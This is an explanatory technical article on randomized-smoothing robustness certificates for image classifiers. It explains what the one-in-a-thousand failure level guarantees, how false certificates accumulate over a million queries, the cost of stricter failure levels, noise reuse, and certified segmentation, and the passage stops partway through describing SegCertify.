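# What Probabilistic Robustness Certificates Guarantee Across Millions of Queries

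## How a sampled robustness certificate works

A robustness certificate is a mathematical statement that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, gives the same answer for every input within a given distance of one particular input. For a small neural network, a program can sometimes prove this outright. For a large one, it is usually inferred by running the network on thousands of randomly disturbed copies of the input. Inference from random samples is occasionally wrong, so these certificates allow a small probability of error, conventionally one in a thousand. The implications for a service that issues millions of certificates depend on exactly which event this probability describes.

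Certificates were developed in response to adversarial perturbations. An attacker can usually take an image that a neural network classifies correctly and compute a change that a person cannot see but that makes the network return another class. Much of the work on certification measures the size of this change by its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the individual pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that even at norm 0.5, modern classifiers often have close to zero accuracy under attack. Researchers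 have proposed many training methods to resist such attacks, but stronger attacks have since broken a good number of them. A certificate does not depend on which attacks are known, because it covers every perturbation up to the stated size.

### Why sampling

Exact verification treats the network as a large system of constraints and searches for a perturbation that changes the answer. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), which is small for image recognition. Faster methods bound the effect of a perturbation layer by layer, but these bounds tend to loosen as they pass through a deep network, and the methods work only with particular architectures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still describes deterministic methods as scaling poorly to large models, and gives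 scalability as the reason randomized smoothing became the most widely used probabilistic method.

That judgement now needs some qualification, because Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built deterministic certificates into networks of one to two billion parameters. They designed every layer so that it never moves two inputs further apart. The gap between the network's top two scores then gives a safe radius directly, with no sampling and no probability of error. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best model for radius 1 classified 41.0% of unperturbed images correctly, and 22.4% both correctly and with a certificate of that radius. Smoothing does much better at the same radius, and it works with whatever classifier a deployer already has. The main obstacle to deterministic certification is therefore now the loss of accuracy rather than the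 size of the network.

### From a class probability to a radius

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary model, the base classifier f, into an idealised smoothed classifier, g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 as PixelDP, with a proof that borrowed from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues gave it its present name and proved the largest radius that can be certified from the class probabilities alone.

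The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a norm of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, while a typical certified radius is around 1. Shifting the centre of such widely spread noisy copies by 1 hardly changes which copies are likely, so the base classifier's votes cannot change much.

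The radius formula makes this precise. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the top class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, g gives that same class for every input closer to x than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.645 at 0.95 and 2.326 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The general theorem uses a separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability, but practitioners mostly replace that bound with 1 − p, which gives the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes missing from the top class usually go to a single runner-up, so this replacement loosens the bound only slightly.

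The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the facts. Suppose that all one knows about f is that it returns class A on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. Fix a perturbation δ and ask which f, among all those that fit, returns A least often around x + δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, the most damaging arrangement places class A where noise around x is common relative to noise around x + δ. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with class A filling the half-space on the near side. For A's share around x to be exactly p, the boundary has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Now move the centre of the noise towards the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖. A's share falls to

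Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary. The certified radius is simply the distance to that boundary, and since this was the worst case, every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so the method suits networks too large to analyse. If only p is known, no formula can certify a larger radius, because beyond R some base classifier with the same p makes g change its answer. For a particular f, the certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius and can be far below it. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version never changes its answer anywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius as close to zero as one likes.

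### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call CERTIFY, which most later work has adopted.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the guessed class.
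3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true probability, at failure level α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses a separate first batch of samples to pick the class because using the same samples to estimate that class's probability would bias the estimate upward. Drawing fresh noise for the second step means the class is fixed before counting begins, so the count follows a binomial distribution. Picking the wrong class does little harm, because any class other than the most likely one has a probability of at most one half, and the procedure will almost always abstain.

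The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For a count of k out of n, it is the smallest p at which the probability of a count of k or higher is at least α. Whatever the true probability is, the bound exceeds it in at most a fraction α of repetitions of the sampling.

As a worked example, let σ = 0.5, and suppose that 95,000 of the 100,000 copies go to the guessed class. The raw share of 0.95 would give a radius of 1.645σ, or 0.822. The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly lower, 0.9478, and Φ⁻¹(0.9478) is 1.624, so CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.812. Protection against an unlucky sample costs about one per cent of the radius here. Other counts, at the same σ and α, give the following:

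| Votes for the guessed class, of 100,000 | Lower bound on p | Radius in units of σ | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,300 | 0.4981 | abstains | abstains |
| 95,000 | 0.9478 | 1.624 | 0.812 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.290 | 1.145 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.811 | 1.906 |

In the first row, the class won a majority, but the margin is too thin to rule out a true probability below one half, so the procedure returns nothing. In the last row, the vote is unanimous, but the radius is still finite because 100,000 agreeing samples cannot exclude a true probability as low as 0.99993. With 10,000 samples, the largest possible radius falls to 3.20σ. Large radii therefore need many samples or a lot of noise, and more noise makes inputs harder for the base classifier to classify. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

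### What the one in a thousand refers to

The guarantee behind all this is Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues' paper. For any base classifier f, noise level σ and input x, it is equivalent to the following bound:

P( CERTIFY returns a class c and a radius R, and g(x + δ) ≠ c for some δ with ‖δ‖ < R ) ≤ α.

In the original wording, the probability is "over the randomness in CERTIFY", which comes only from the noise samples. The input is fixed, so the bound holds for each x separately, whether x is a typical photograph, an unusual one, or one built by an attacker who cannot foresee the noise. The attacker's choice of perturbation is not random either, because the event inside the brackets covers every perturbation shorter than R. The model's weights are also fixed. α limits how often CERTIFY would issue a false certificate if it were run repeatedly on the same input with fresh noise. At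 α = 0.001, a thousand such runs would produce at most one false certificate on average.

With probability at least 1 − α, the lower bound is below the true probability of the guessed class. When the bound is below that probability and above one half, the radius formula applies and the certificate is true.

The proposition does not give the probability that a certificate already issued is true. That certificate is either true or false, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) makes the general point that confidence intervals carry no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate. The proposition also does not bound the share of issued certificates that are false. For example, the first batch of samples may pick a class whose true probability is 0.499 while a single rival class has the other 0.501. Nearly every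 such run abstains, which is consistent with the proposition, but every certificate that is issued names the wrong class and is therefore false.

α is an upper bound on the rate of false certificates, and the actual rate is often lower. One reason is that the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative. Voráček points out that it cannot fail when the true probability is above the nth root of α (0.99993 for the standard settings), since even a unanimous vote does not raise the bound that high. Voráček also proposes a randomised version of the interval that fails with probability exactly α, which removes this conservatism and yields larger radii. Another reason is that when the bound is too high, the certificate is false only if g changes its answer within the slightly overstated radius, which requires a base classifier close to the worst case. It is hard to know how much this lowers the rate for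 a real network, and a deployer cannot count on it.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, because its false positive rates, though typically below 0.1%, are not zero. They are right about that, but the 0.1% looks like the conventional setting of α, a limit chosen in advance for each run rather than a measured frequency. A deployer can lower α by taking more samples or accepting a smaller radius.

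### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate can be true even when the classifier's answer is wrong. CERTIFY does not use the correct label, and a smoothed classifier can give the same wrong label to an image and everything near it. Such mistakes are common, since Cohen and colleagues' most accurate ImageNet model in their main results classified only 67% of unperturbed test images correctly. Research papers report "certified accuracy", the share of test images that receive both the right class and a large enough radius. A live service has no correct labels to compare against, so its operators cannot separate correct certified answers from wrong ones.

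The certificate also covers only changes of the stated kind and size. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels or rotating it slightly can produce an ℓ2 change far beyond any certified radius, although a person would call it the same picture. Other noise distributions give certificates for other kinds of change, and each needs its own proof. The protected region is centred on the input the service received. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate covers the original only if it lies within distance R of the altered one.

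Finally, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. *Position* (2025) describes smoothing as recasting the model as a smoothed classifier and certifying that classifier. The base classifier remains as fragile as before. If a deployer certifies g but answers users with a single ordinary run of f to save time, the certificate does not cover those answers. Even a service that answers by voting over noisy copies of the input only estimates g, and its vote can fail or abstain.

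### The other "probabilistic robustness"

A separate line of research uses almost the same words for a different property. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness as the proportion of random perturbations within a given distance of an input that leave the model's answer unchanged. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) expresses the same quantity as one minus an attack's success probability, which is the chance that a random perturbation raises some wrong class's score to at least that of the right class. The paper traces the idea to Webb and colleagues (2018). Under this definition, a model can count as robust even if harmful perturbations exist, provided they are rare.

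Suppose one random perturbation in a million changes a model's answer within some radius. That may be acceptable for a camera with sensor noise, and Zhao argues that measuring how rare such failures are suits safety in benign surroundings better than a worst-case measure. But an attacker will search for a perturbation that works instead of drawing one at random. A smoothing certificate for that model at that radius would be false, however rare the failures are. Zhao therefore groups randomized smoothing with the worst-case methods, since it is used to find a radius within which no harmful perturbation exists.

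The two approaches are easy to confuse because both sample random noise and both end with a small probability. In a smoothing certificate, that probability is the chance that sampling error produced a false certificate, and the claim covers every input within the radius. The other approach allows some harmful neighbours. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists a version that caps both the share of harmful neighbours and the probability that the share exceeds its cap, because a finite sample cannot verify the share itself. The smoothing radius formula also uses a proportion of this kind, the p that CERTIFY estimates for the base classifier under Gaussian noise. The formula converts p into a statement without exceptions about the smoothed classifier.

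### Certified accuracy since 2019

In the first ImageNet results, PixelDP certified 16% of images at radius 0.5, and Cohen and colleagues raised that to 49% within the same year. The largest later gain came from better base classifiers. Carlini and colleagues built one by putting a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies to the pair because it assumes nothing about f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen to make this mismatch as harmful as possible.

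Certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, by radius:

| Work | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | – |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 (deterministic) | – | 22.4 | – | – |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the first three report the best noise level for each radius, so no single system achieves the whole row. A deployer has to choose one σ, and a σ that does well at one radius can fail at another. In Sun and colleagues' tests, an off-the-shelf model with σ = 0.5 reached 52.4% at radius 1.0 but zero at radius 2.0, because 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.20σ, or 1.60. Their own system uses a second smoothed model to pick σ for each input. That choice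 also needs a certificate, so they split the 0.001 evenly between the two certificates. Their system scores a few points lower at small radii but reaches 17.0% at radius 2.0.

Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 test images. The 64% at radius 1.0 therefore has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method scored 59% in the same test, a difference of five images.

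## A million image queries at a failure level of one in a thousand

Suppose a service receives a million images and runs CERTIFY once on each with the standard settings: a failure level of 0.001 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes this two-batch procedure as the typical implementation. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses the 110 seconds per ImageNet image from the 2019 experiments to estimate that 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). At that speed, a million images would take about 30,600 GPU-hours, or three and a half years on a single GPU.

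Each run has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. The calculations below apply that limit to all one million runs. They are worked examples except where a source is cited.

### What the runs can add up to

The simplest total is the expected number of false certificates, which is the sum of the individual probabilities and so is at most 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. This bound holds even if the queries are dependent, which makes it the most reliable of the totals. The million queries include those on which CERTIFY abstains, so if the service abstains often, the false share of the certificates it issues can exceed 0.1%.

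A deployer may prefer to promise that no certificate is false at all. With fresh noise for every query, the chance of at least one false certificate in m queries is at most

1 − (1 − α)^m.

If every run fails at the full permitted rate, the chance of at least one false certificate passes one half at the 693rd query and reaches 63% at the thousandth. Over a million queries, a false certificate is practically certain. Even if runs failed only once in a million, a thousand times less often than α permits, the chance over a million queries would still be 63%.

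Between an average and an all-or-nothing promise lies a limit on the count that holds with high probability. Cohen and colleagues derive one as a step in the proof of their Theorem 6. Give each query a variable that is 1 if its certificate is false and 0 otherwise. Its mean is at most α and its variance at most α(1 − α). Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded variables can rise above its mean, given their variance. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the number of false certificates in m queries is at most

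αm + √(2mα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

For a million queries with α and ρ both at 0.001, the terms in Bernstein's inequality are 1,000, 117.5 and 2.3, so the number of failures stays below about 1,120 with 99.9% probability. An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly lower limit, near 1,100.

| Queries | Expected false certificates, at most | Chance of at least one, at most | Limit with 99.9% probability | The same limit as a share of queries |
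|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% | 5.4 | 1.09% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 7.0 | 0.70% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 24.1 | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1,119.8 | 0.11% |

The limits still hold when users choose each image after seeing the earlier answers, provided that every run draws fresh noise. Each run then fails with probability at most α regardless of earlier results, so the number of failures is no more likely to exceed any given value than a binomial count with rate α.

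### The 500-image test

Theorem 6 itself serves a different purpose, which is to correct published accuracy figures. Researchers who publish a certified accuracy treat every certificate as true, although a few may be false. Let Y be the number of test images, out of m, that they count as correctly certified. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy is at least

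(1/(1 − α)) × (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

Cohen and colleagues tried this on 500 ImageNet test images with σ = 0.25 and α = ρ = 0.001. When they plotted the uncorrected accuracy and the lower bound against the radius, the two lines almost overlapped, so they left the correction out of their other results.

For 500 images, the three terms subtracted in the formula total 0.0109, about one percentage point, or five images. That is hard to see on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%, and it wouldn't change the ranking of any two methods that differ by a worthwhile margin. Most of the correction accounts for the small size of the test set, and only half an image comes from the expected number of false certificates.

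The test applies two formulas to the same runs. It doesn't measure how often certificates are false, because nobody checked any of the 500 certificates against the true smoothed classifier. The correction shrinks from 1.09% at 500 images to 0.11% at a million, but the number of possibly false certificates rises from 5 to 1,120. A researcher comparing methods cares about the percentage, but a service operator has to plan for the count if each false certificate can let through a forged document or a misread scan.

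### Why the real count should be lower

The limit of 1,000 failures assumes that every query fails as often as α allows. How far real services stay below it depends heavily on whether they choose the radius in advance.

Suppose a service promises one preset radius r and abstains whenever CERTIFY returns a smaller one. An input can then receive a false certificate only if the smoothed classifier changes its answer within r of that input. For all other inputs, the promise is true whatever noise is sampled. Cohen and colleagues use this fact in their proof, where the inequality first contains only the number of inputs whose answer changes within r. They replace that number with m, the total number of inputs, because nobody can observe it. If the answer changes within r for half of the million images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 500, and the 99.9% limit is about 585.

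Most of those half-million inputs carry almost no risk. Suppose the preset radius is σ, which requires a class probability of 0.8413. With 100,000 samples, CERTIFY needs about 84,490 votes for the class to issue the certificate. An input with a true probability just below 0.8413 gets that many about once in a thousand runs. At a true probability of 0.84, the chance is roughly one in 100,000, and at 0.83 it is below one in 10³⁰. A probability of 0.83 corresponds to a radius of 0.954σ, so an input whose radius is about 5% below σ will never get a false certificate in practice. Voráček likewise observes that the probability of the opposite mistake, rejecting a robust input, falls exponentially with the number of samples at a constant distance from the threshold. With 1,000 samples, a true probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, it is about 2 in a billion.

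The total therefore depends on how many inputs lie just under the threshold. If the top-class probabilities of the million images were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the expected number of false certificates at radius σ would be about 0.6, against the guaranteed limit of 1,000. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) plots these probabilities for several published models and finds most of them in a narrow band close to 1, which would leave even fewer inputs near the threshold of 0.84. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports more dispersed probabilities in its networks, with lower values on average when σ is large. Neither pattern puts anywhere near a million images just under the threshold.

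An attacker could push the number of failures toward 1,000, though. They can gradually blend a robust image into a less robust one to look for the point where the service starts to abstain, then submit inputs from just beyond it. The failure rate on such inputs can approach α. The figure of 1,000 therefore holds for any traffic, but 0.6 applies only to ordinary traffic.

#### When the samples choose the radius

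CERTIFY as published reports the largest radius that its samples support instead of testing a preset one, so errors are not limited to inputs near a fixed threshold. The lower bound on an input's top-class probability can exceed the true value unless that value is so close to 1 that the bound cannot reach it. At a true probability of 0.95, for example, the bound is too high in nearly one run in a thousand, or close to 1,000 times across a million such inputs.

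An overshoot produces a false certificate only if the base classifier is close to the worst case, as two-class linear classifiers are. Cohen and colleagues prove that these classifiers always have a class-changing perturbation just beyond the radius given by the formula. For them, every overshoot produces a false certificate, so the rate of false certificates can reach the full 0.1%.

The overshoots are tiny, however. In the example with a true probability of 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the true formula radius is 0.822, and a failed run overstates it by about 0.001 on average. A service can therefore reduce false certificates by rounding every radius down to a multiple of 0.05 before reporting it. The input in the example then gets a reported radius of 0.80, and its certificate would be false only if the computed radius reached 0.85, which is practically impossible. Only inputs whose true radius is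 just below a multiple of 0.05 remain at risk. If probabilities are evenly spread, rounding would cut the expected number of false certificates in a million from nearly 1,000 to about 14. The guaranteed limit stays the same, because an attacker can deliberately choose inputs just below those multiples.

### The price of a stricter level

An operator who wants a guarantee that holds for any traffic has to lower α. By the union bound, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most the sum of the chances for each query. Running each of a million queries at α = 0.001/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹ therefore keeps that chance to at most 0.1%.

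Statisticians call this division the Bonferroni correction, and it is already common inside certification methods. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses it to divide the failure level of one certificate among the classes, and notes that it remains valid when the tests depend on one another. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) divides the level among many certificates that must all hold, and also uses the Holm correction, a refinement for results that arrive as a batch. The operator has to know the number of queries in advance, or at least set an upper limit on it.

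A failure level a million times stricter sounds ruinous, but it costs little when the samples are plentiful. The most favourable case, in which all n samples agree, shows why. The lower bound is then α^(1/n), which leaves a possible remainder of

1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n

for all the other classes together. The failure level enters only through its logarithm. Going from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ raises ln(1/α) from 6.9 to 20.7, so a millionfold reduction merely triples the remainder. The normal distribution then softens the effect on the radius, because far out in its tail a small step changes the probability a great deal.

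Largest possible radius, in units of σ:

| Samples per query | α = 10⁻³ | α = 10⁻⁹ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.53 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.87 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.04 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 41% |

Tripling the number of samples exactly restores the old maximum, since (10⁻⁹)^(1/(3n)) equals (10⁻³)^(1/n). Further growth in traffic lowers the maximum only slightly. Keeping the same 0.1% guarantee over a billion queries requires α = 10⁻¹², which lowers the maximum from 3.53σ to 3.45σ at 100,000 samples.

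With 100 samples, the same guarantee shrinks the certified radius considerably. The remainder is already 6.7% at the ordinary failure level and rises to 18.7% at the stricter one, where the normal distribution no longer does much to soften the effect on the radius. Cutting the sample size to save computing time therefore leaves much less room for a strict failure level.

Ordinary images, on which the samples don't all agree, lose even less at 100,000 samples. A class with 95,000 votes gets a radius of 1.624σ at α = 0.001 and about 1.605σ at 10⁻⁹, and one with 99,000 votes goes from 2.290σ to about 2.257σ. The loss is just over one per cent in both cases. Voráček notes that the width of the interval grows roughly with √(ln(1/α)/n) as long as the probability is not too near 0 or 1. Between these two levels of α the margin almost doubles, so an operator needs nearly four times as many samples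 to restore it. Each image already takes 110 seconds, so few operators would take that many more samples to recover about one per cent of the radius.

Seferis and colleagues derive an approximation for the average certified radius over a whole test set. With n samples, the average is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of what unlimited sampling would give, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. This value is 3.09 for α = 10⁻³ and 6.00 for α = 10⁻⁹. With 100,000 samples, the estimated fraction is 98.4% at α = 10⁻³ and 96.9% at α = 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 samples, the fractions fall to 84% and 69%.

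The second pair is probably too optimistic. In their own ImageNet measurements at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the average radius fell from 0.477 with 10,000 samples to 0.333 with 1,000, a 30% loss, while the approximation predicts about 12%. The gap is probably because the prediction relies on a normal approximation that works badly for probabilities near 1, and most of the images have such probabilities. This error matters much less with 100,000 samples, and the result there agrees with a plot by Cohen and colleagues showing that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

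### The answer a user receives

So far, a failure has meant a false statement about the smoothed classifier g. Users receive only estimates of g's answers, and each estimate can fail separately.

When CERTIFY processes an image x, one failure level covers both the class and the certified radius. But if somebody later submits another image x′ within that radius of x, the service has to draw noise again and take a new vote.

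Cohen and colleagues provide a procedure for this that takes less computation, called PREDICT. It draws n noisy copies, finds the two classes with the most votes, and tests whether the gap between them could be due to chance. PREDICT returns the leading class if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. For any fixed input, it returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of test images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

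The user's guarantee now depends on both certification and prediction. For a fixed image x and neighbour x′, it fails if the service certifies x with a radius that includes x′ and later returns a different class for x′. This can happen only if the certificate was false or PREDICT got g's answer wrong, each with probability at most 0.001. The probability of failure is therefore at most 0.002, and the expected number of failures across a million such pairs can reach 2,000. An operator who wants to stay at 0.001 overall can set the failure level of each stage to 0.0005, which hardly changes the radius.

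An attacker's repeated attempts don't change whether an issued certificate is true, but each new vote is another chance of error. On an input where PREDICT errs at its full permitted rate, 693 attempts give an even chance of at least one wrong answer. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) raises this point against a reported attack on smoothing certificates. The attack seemed to rely on a plain majority vote at the perturbed image x′, and with enough candidates such a search will find a wrong vote by luck alone. A wrong vote still gives the user a wrong answer, but refuting the certificate requires enough samples at x′ to show with confidence that g itself returns another class.

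A true certificate also doesn't guarantee that PREDICT will answer. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain most of the time by moving an image almost to the edge of the certified region, where the right class has just over half of the probability and a rival just under half. For a certificate with σ = 0.5 and radius 0.812, the worst-case formula from the radius proof guarantees the certified class only 51.0% of the probability at a distance of 0.80. PREDICT with 1,000 copies and α = 0.001 needs 553 votes to answer, and in the worst case it reaches that number about once in 300 tries. A service that skipped the test and returned the majority class would always answer, but it could be wrong about a quarter of the time even though the certificate is true.

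Promising a smaller radius solves most of this problem. At a distance of 0.68, the top class's guaranteed share is 60.4%. If the certificate is true, PREDICT then abstains in fewer than one run in 1,000, and the chance that a rival collects 553 votes is negligible. Reducing the radius by 0.13 therefore lets the operator make a promise about the answers users get, not just about g. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar variant of their theorem, which would certify the region where the top class leads by a set margin.

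Research on attacks and deployment has found the same gap. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) attacked smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, by averaging over noisy copies to estimate the direction in which to change the image. With a single copy, the attack did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. It grew stronger up to about 128 copies and did not noticeably improve after that, so the attacker needs few samples compared with the defender. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing as a practical defence against black-box attacks, which use only a classifier's answers. They found a major mismatch between the settings that give large certificates and those that defeat such attacks while preserving accuracy. Park and colleagues face another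 version of the gap, because their system answers with a single run of a separate network. Confirming directly that this network agrees with g would require the heavy sampling they want to avoid.

### Reusing the noise

An engineer could save work by drawing one set of 100,000 noise patterns and using it for all million images, instead of drawing a new set for each. If each image is chosen without knowledge of the noise, its chance of a false certificate is still at most α, because the patterns are still independent of one another. The expected number of false certificates therefore stays at 1,000 or less, and the Bonferroni correction still works.

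The limit of 1,120 no longer holds, because Bernstein's inequality needs the queries to fail independently. When queries share noise, one unlucky set of noise samples can make many certificates false at once. In the extreme case, users submit the same image a million times. All the runs give identical results, so with probability up to 0.001 all million certificates are false, and otherwise none are. The expected number is still 1,000, but the chance of any false certificate drops from near certainty to 0.1%. If only the expected number is known, the lowest limit on the count that can be guaranteed with 99.9% probability is the full million. For varied images, the outcome falls between this case and independent failures, depending on how similarly the network treats the images.

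A worse problem is that each answer reveals something about the fixed noise patterns, so a patient user can search for images on which those patterns give a misleading vote. CERTIFY's guarantee doesn't cover such images because they depend on the noise, so even the bound on the expected total number of failures no longer holds. Reusing noise is therefore safe for a fixed collection of images but not for a public service.

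Ugare and colleagues avoid this difficulty when they reuse noise to renew certificates after a change to the model. Engineers often compress a network before deployment, for instance by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, and the old certificates don't automatically apply to the compressed version. The method keeps the random seeds and the original network's votes for each image. It regenerates some of the same noisy copies, runs only the new network on them, and counts how often the two networks disagree. It uses this count to compute an upper bound ζ on the probability of disagreement. If the original network returns the top class with probability at least p, the new one does so with probability at least p − ζ, and the new radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ).

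The saving arises because disagreements are rare, and a rare event takes fewer samples to measure to a given precision than one that happens about half the time. With 8-bit weights and 1,000 samples, ζ averaged 0.006 for an ImageNet network. Applying that value to the certificate with a lower bound of 0.9478 would reduce the radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.812 to 0.785. The largest speedup was 4.1-fold, for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, where certifying 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. On ImageNet, the speedup at comparable settings was 1.2- to 1.3-fold.

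The estimates of p and ζ share the same noise, so they are not independent. The proof allows each bound a 0.001 chance of failing and adds the two, which is valid even without independence. Ugare and colleagues therefore compare their method with ordinary certification at a failure level of 0.002. Across a million images, the expected number of false certificates for the new model is at most 2,000.

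Certifying several updates against the same original lowers the total failure bound for each image. If an operator certifies ten compressed versions this way, the original bound's failure probability is counted only once, so the chance of any false certificate for that image is at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.011, compared with 0.020 for ten separate certifications at 0.002. However, a bad original estimate affects all ten versions. The operator also has to fix each new version before looking at its results on the stored seeds. If a tuning program tries many compressed networks and keeps the one with the best certificates on those seeds, it selects partly for luck with that noise, and the 0.002 bound no longer holds for the chosen network.

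## Two million pixels in one image

Many vision systems give an answer for every pixel instead of one for the whole image. In semantic segmentation, a network labels each pixel with the kind of thing it shows, such as road, car or person. Images in Cityscapes, a standard benchmark of street scenes, are 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, so certifying the segmentation of one image can involve 2,097,152 claims, about twice as many as a classification service makes over a million queries. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduced SegCertify, the first smoothing method that scales to this number.

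### Why the direct approaches fail

One way to reuse CERTIFY is to treat the entire map of labels as a single class. Two maps then count as the same answer only if they match at every pixel, and one exact map has to appear on more than half of the noisy copies. If each pixel independently changed its label on one noisy copy in a million, the usual map would appear on only about 12% of the copies.

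The alternative is to run CERTIFY on each pixel separately, using the same noisy copies for all of them, and report the smallest radius. A single pixel on the edge of a car, where the label flips between car and road, can then make the procedure abstain on the whole image. At a failure level of 0.001 per pixel, the expected number of false pixel certificates can reach 2,097 per image, and the union bound on the chance of at least one is above 1, which is no guarantee.

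Dividing α by the number of pixels fixes the second problem but not the first. It also requires more noisy copies of each image, which a segmentation network is slow to process. A stricter level makes little difference to a classifier that already uses 100,000 copies, but Fischer and colleagues' timings imply that segmentation takes about 0.4 seconds per copy of a Cityscapes image. At that speed, 100,000 copies would take 11 hours. Their experiments on these images use between 100 and 500.

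### How SegCertify works

SegCertify fixes the radius in advance and excludes individual pixels that don't qualify. The operator chooses a threshold τ of at least 0.5 and below 1, and a pixel qualifies if its most likely class has a probability above τ under noise. By the usual radius formula, every qualifying pixel keeps its class within R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.25, a threshold of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.17, and 0.95 gives 0.41.

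1. Segment a few noisy copies of the image (10 in the Cityscapes tests) and take each pixel's most frequent class as the guess.
2. Segment n fresh noisy copies and count, for each pixel, how many agree with the guess.
3. Compute a p-value for each pixel, which is the probability of at least that many agreeing copies if the true probability were exactly τ.
4. Compare the p-values with limits that allow for the number of pixels. Certify the pixels that pass and abstain on the rest.

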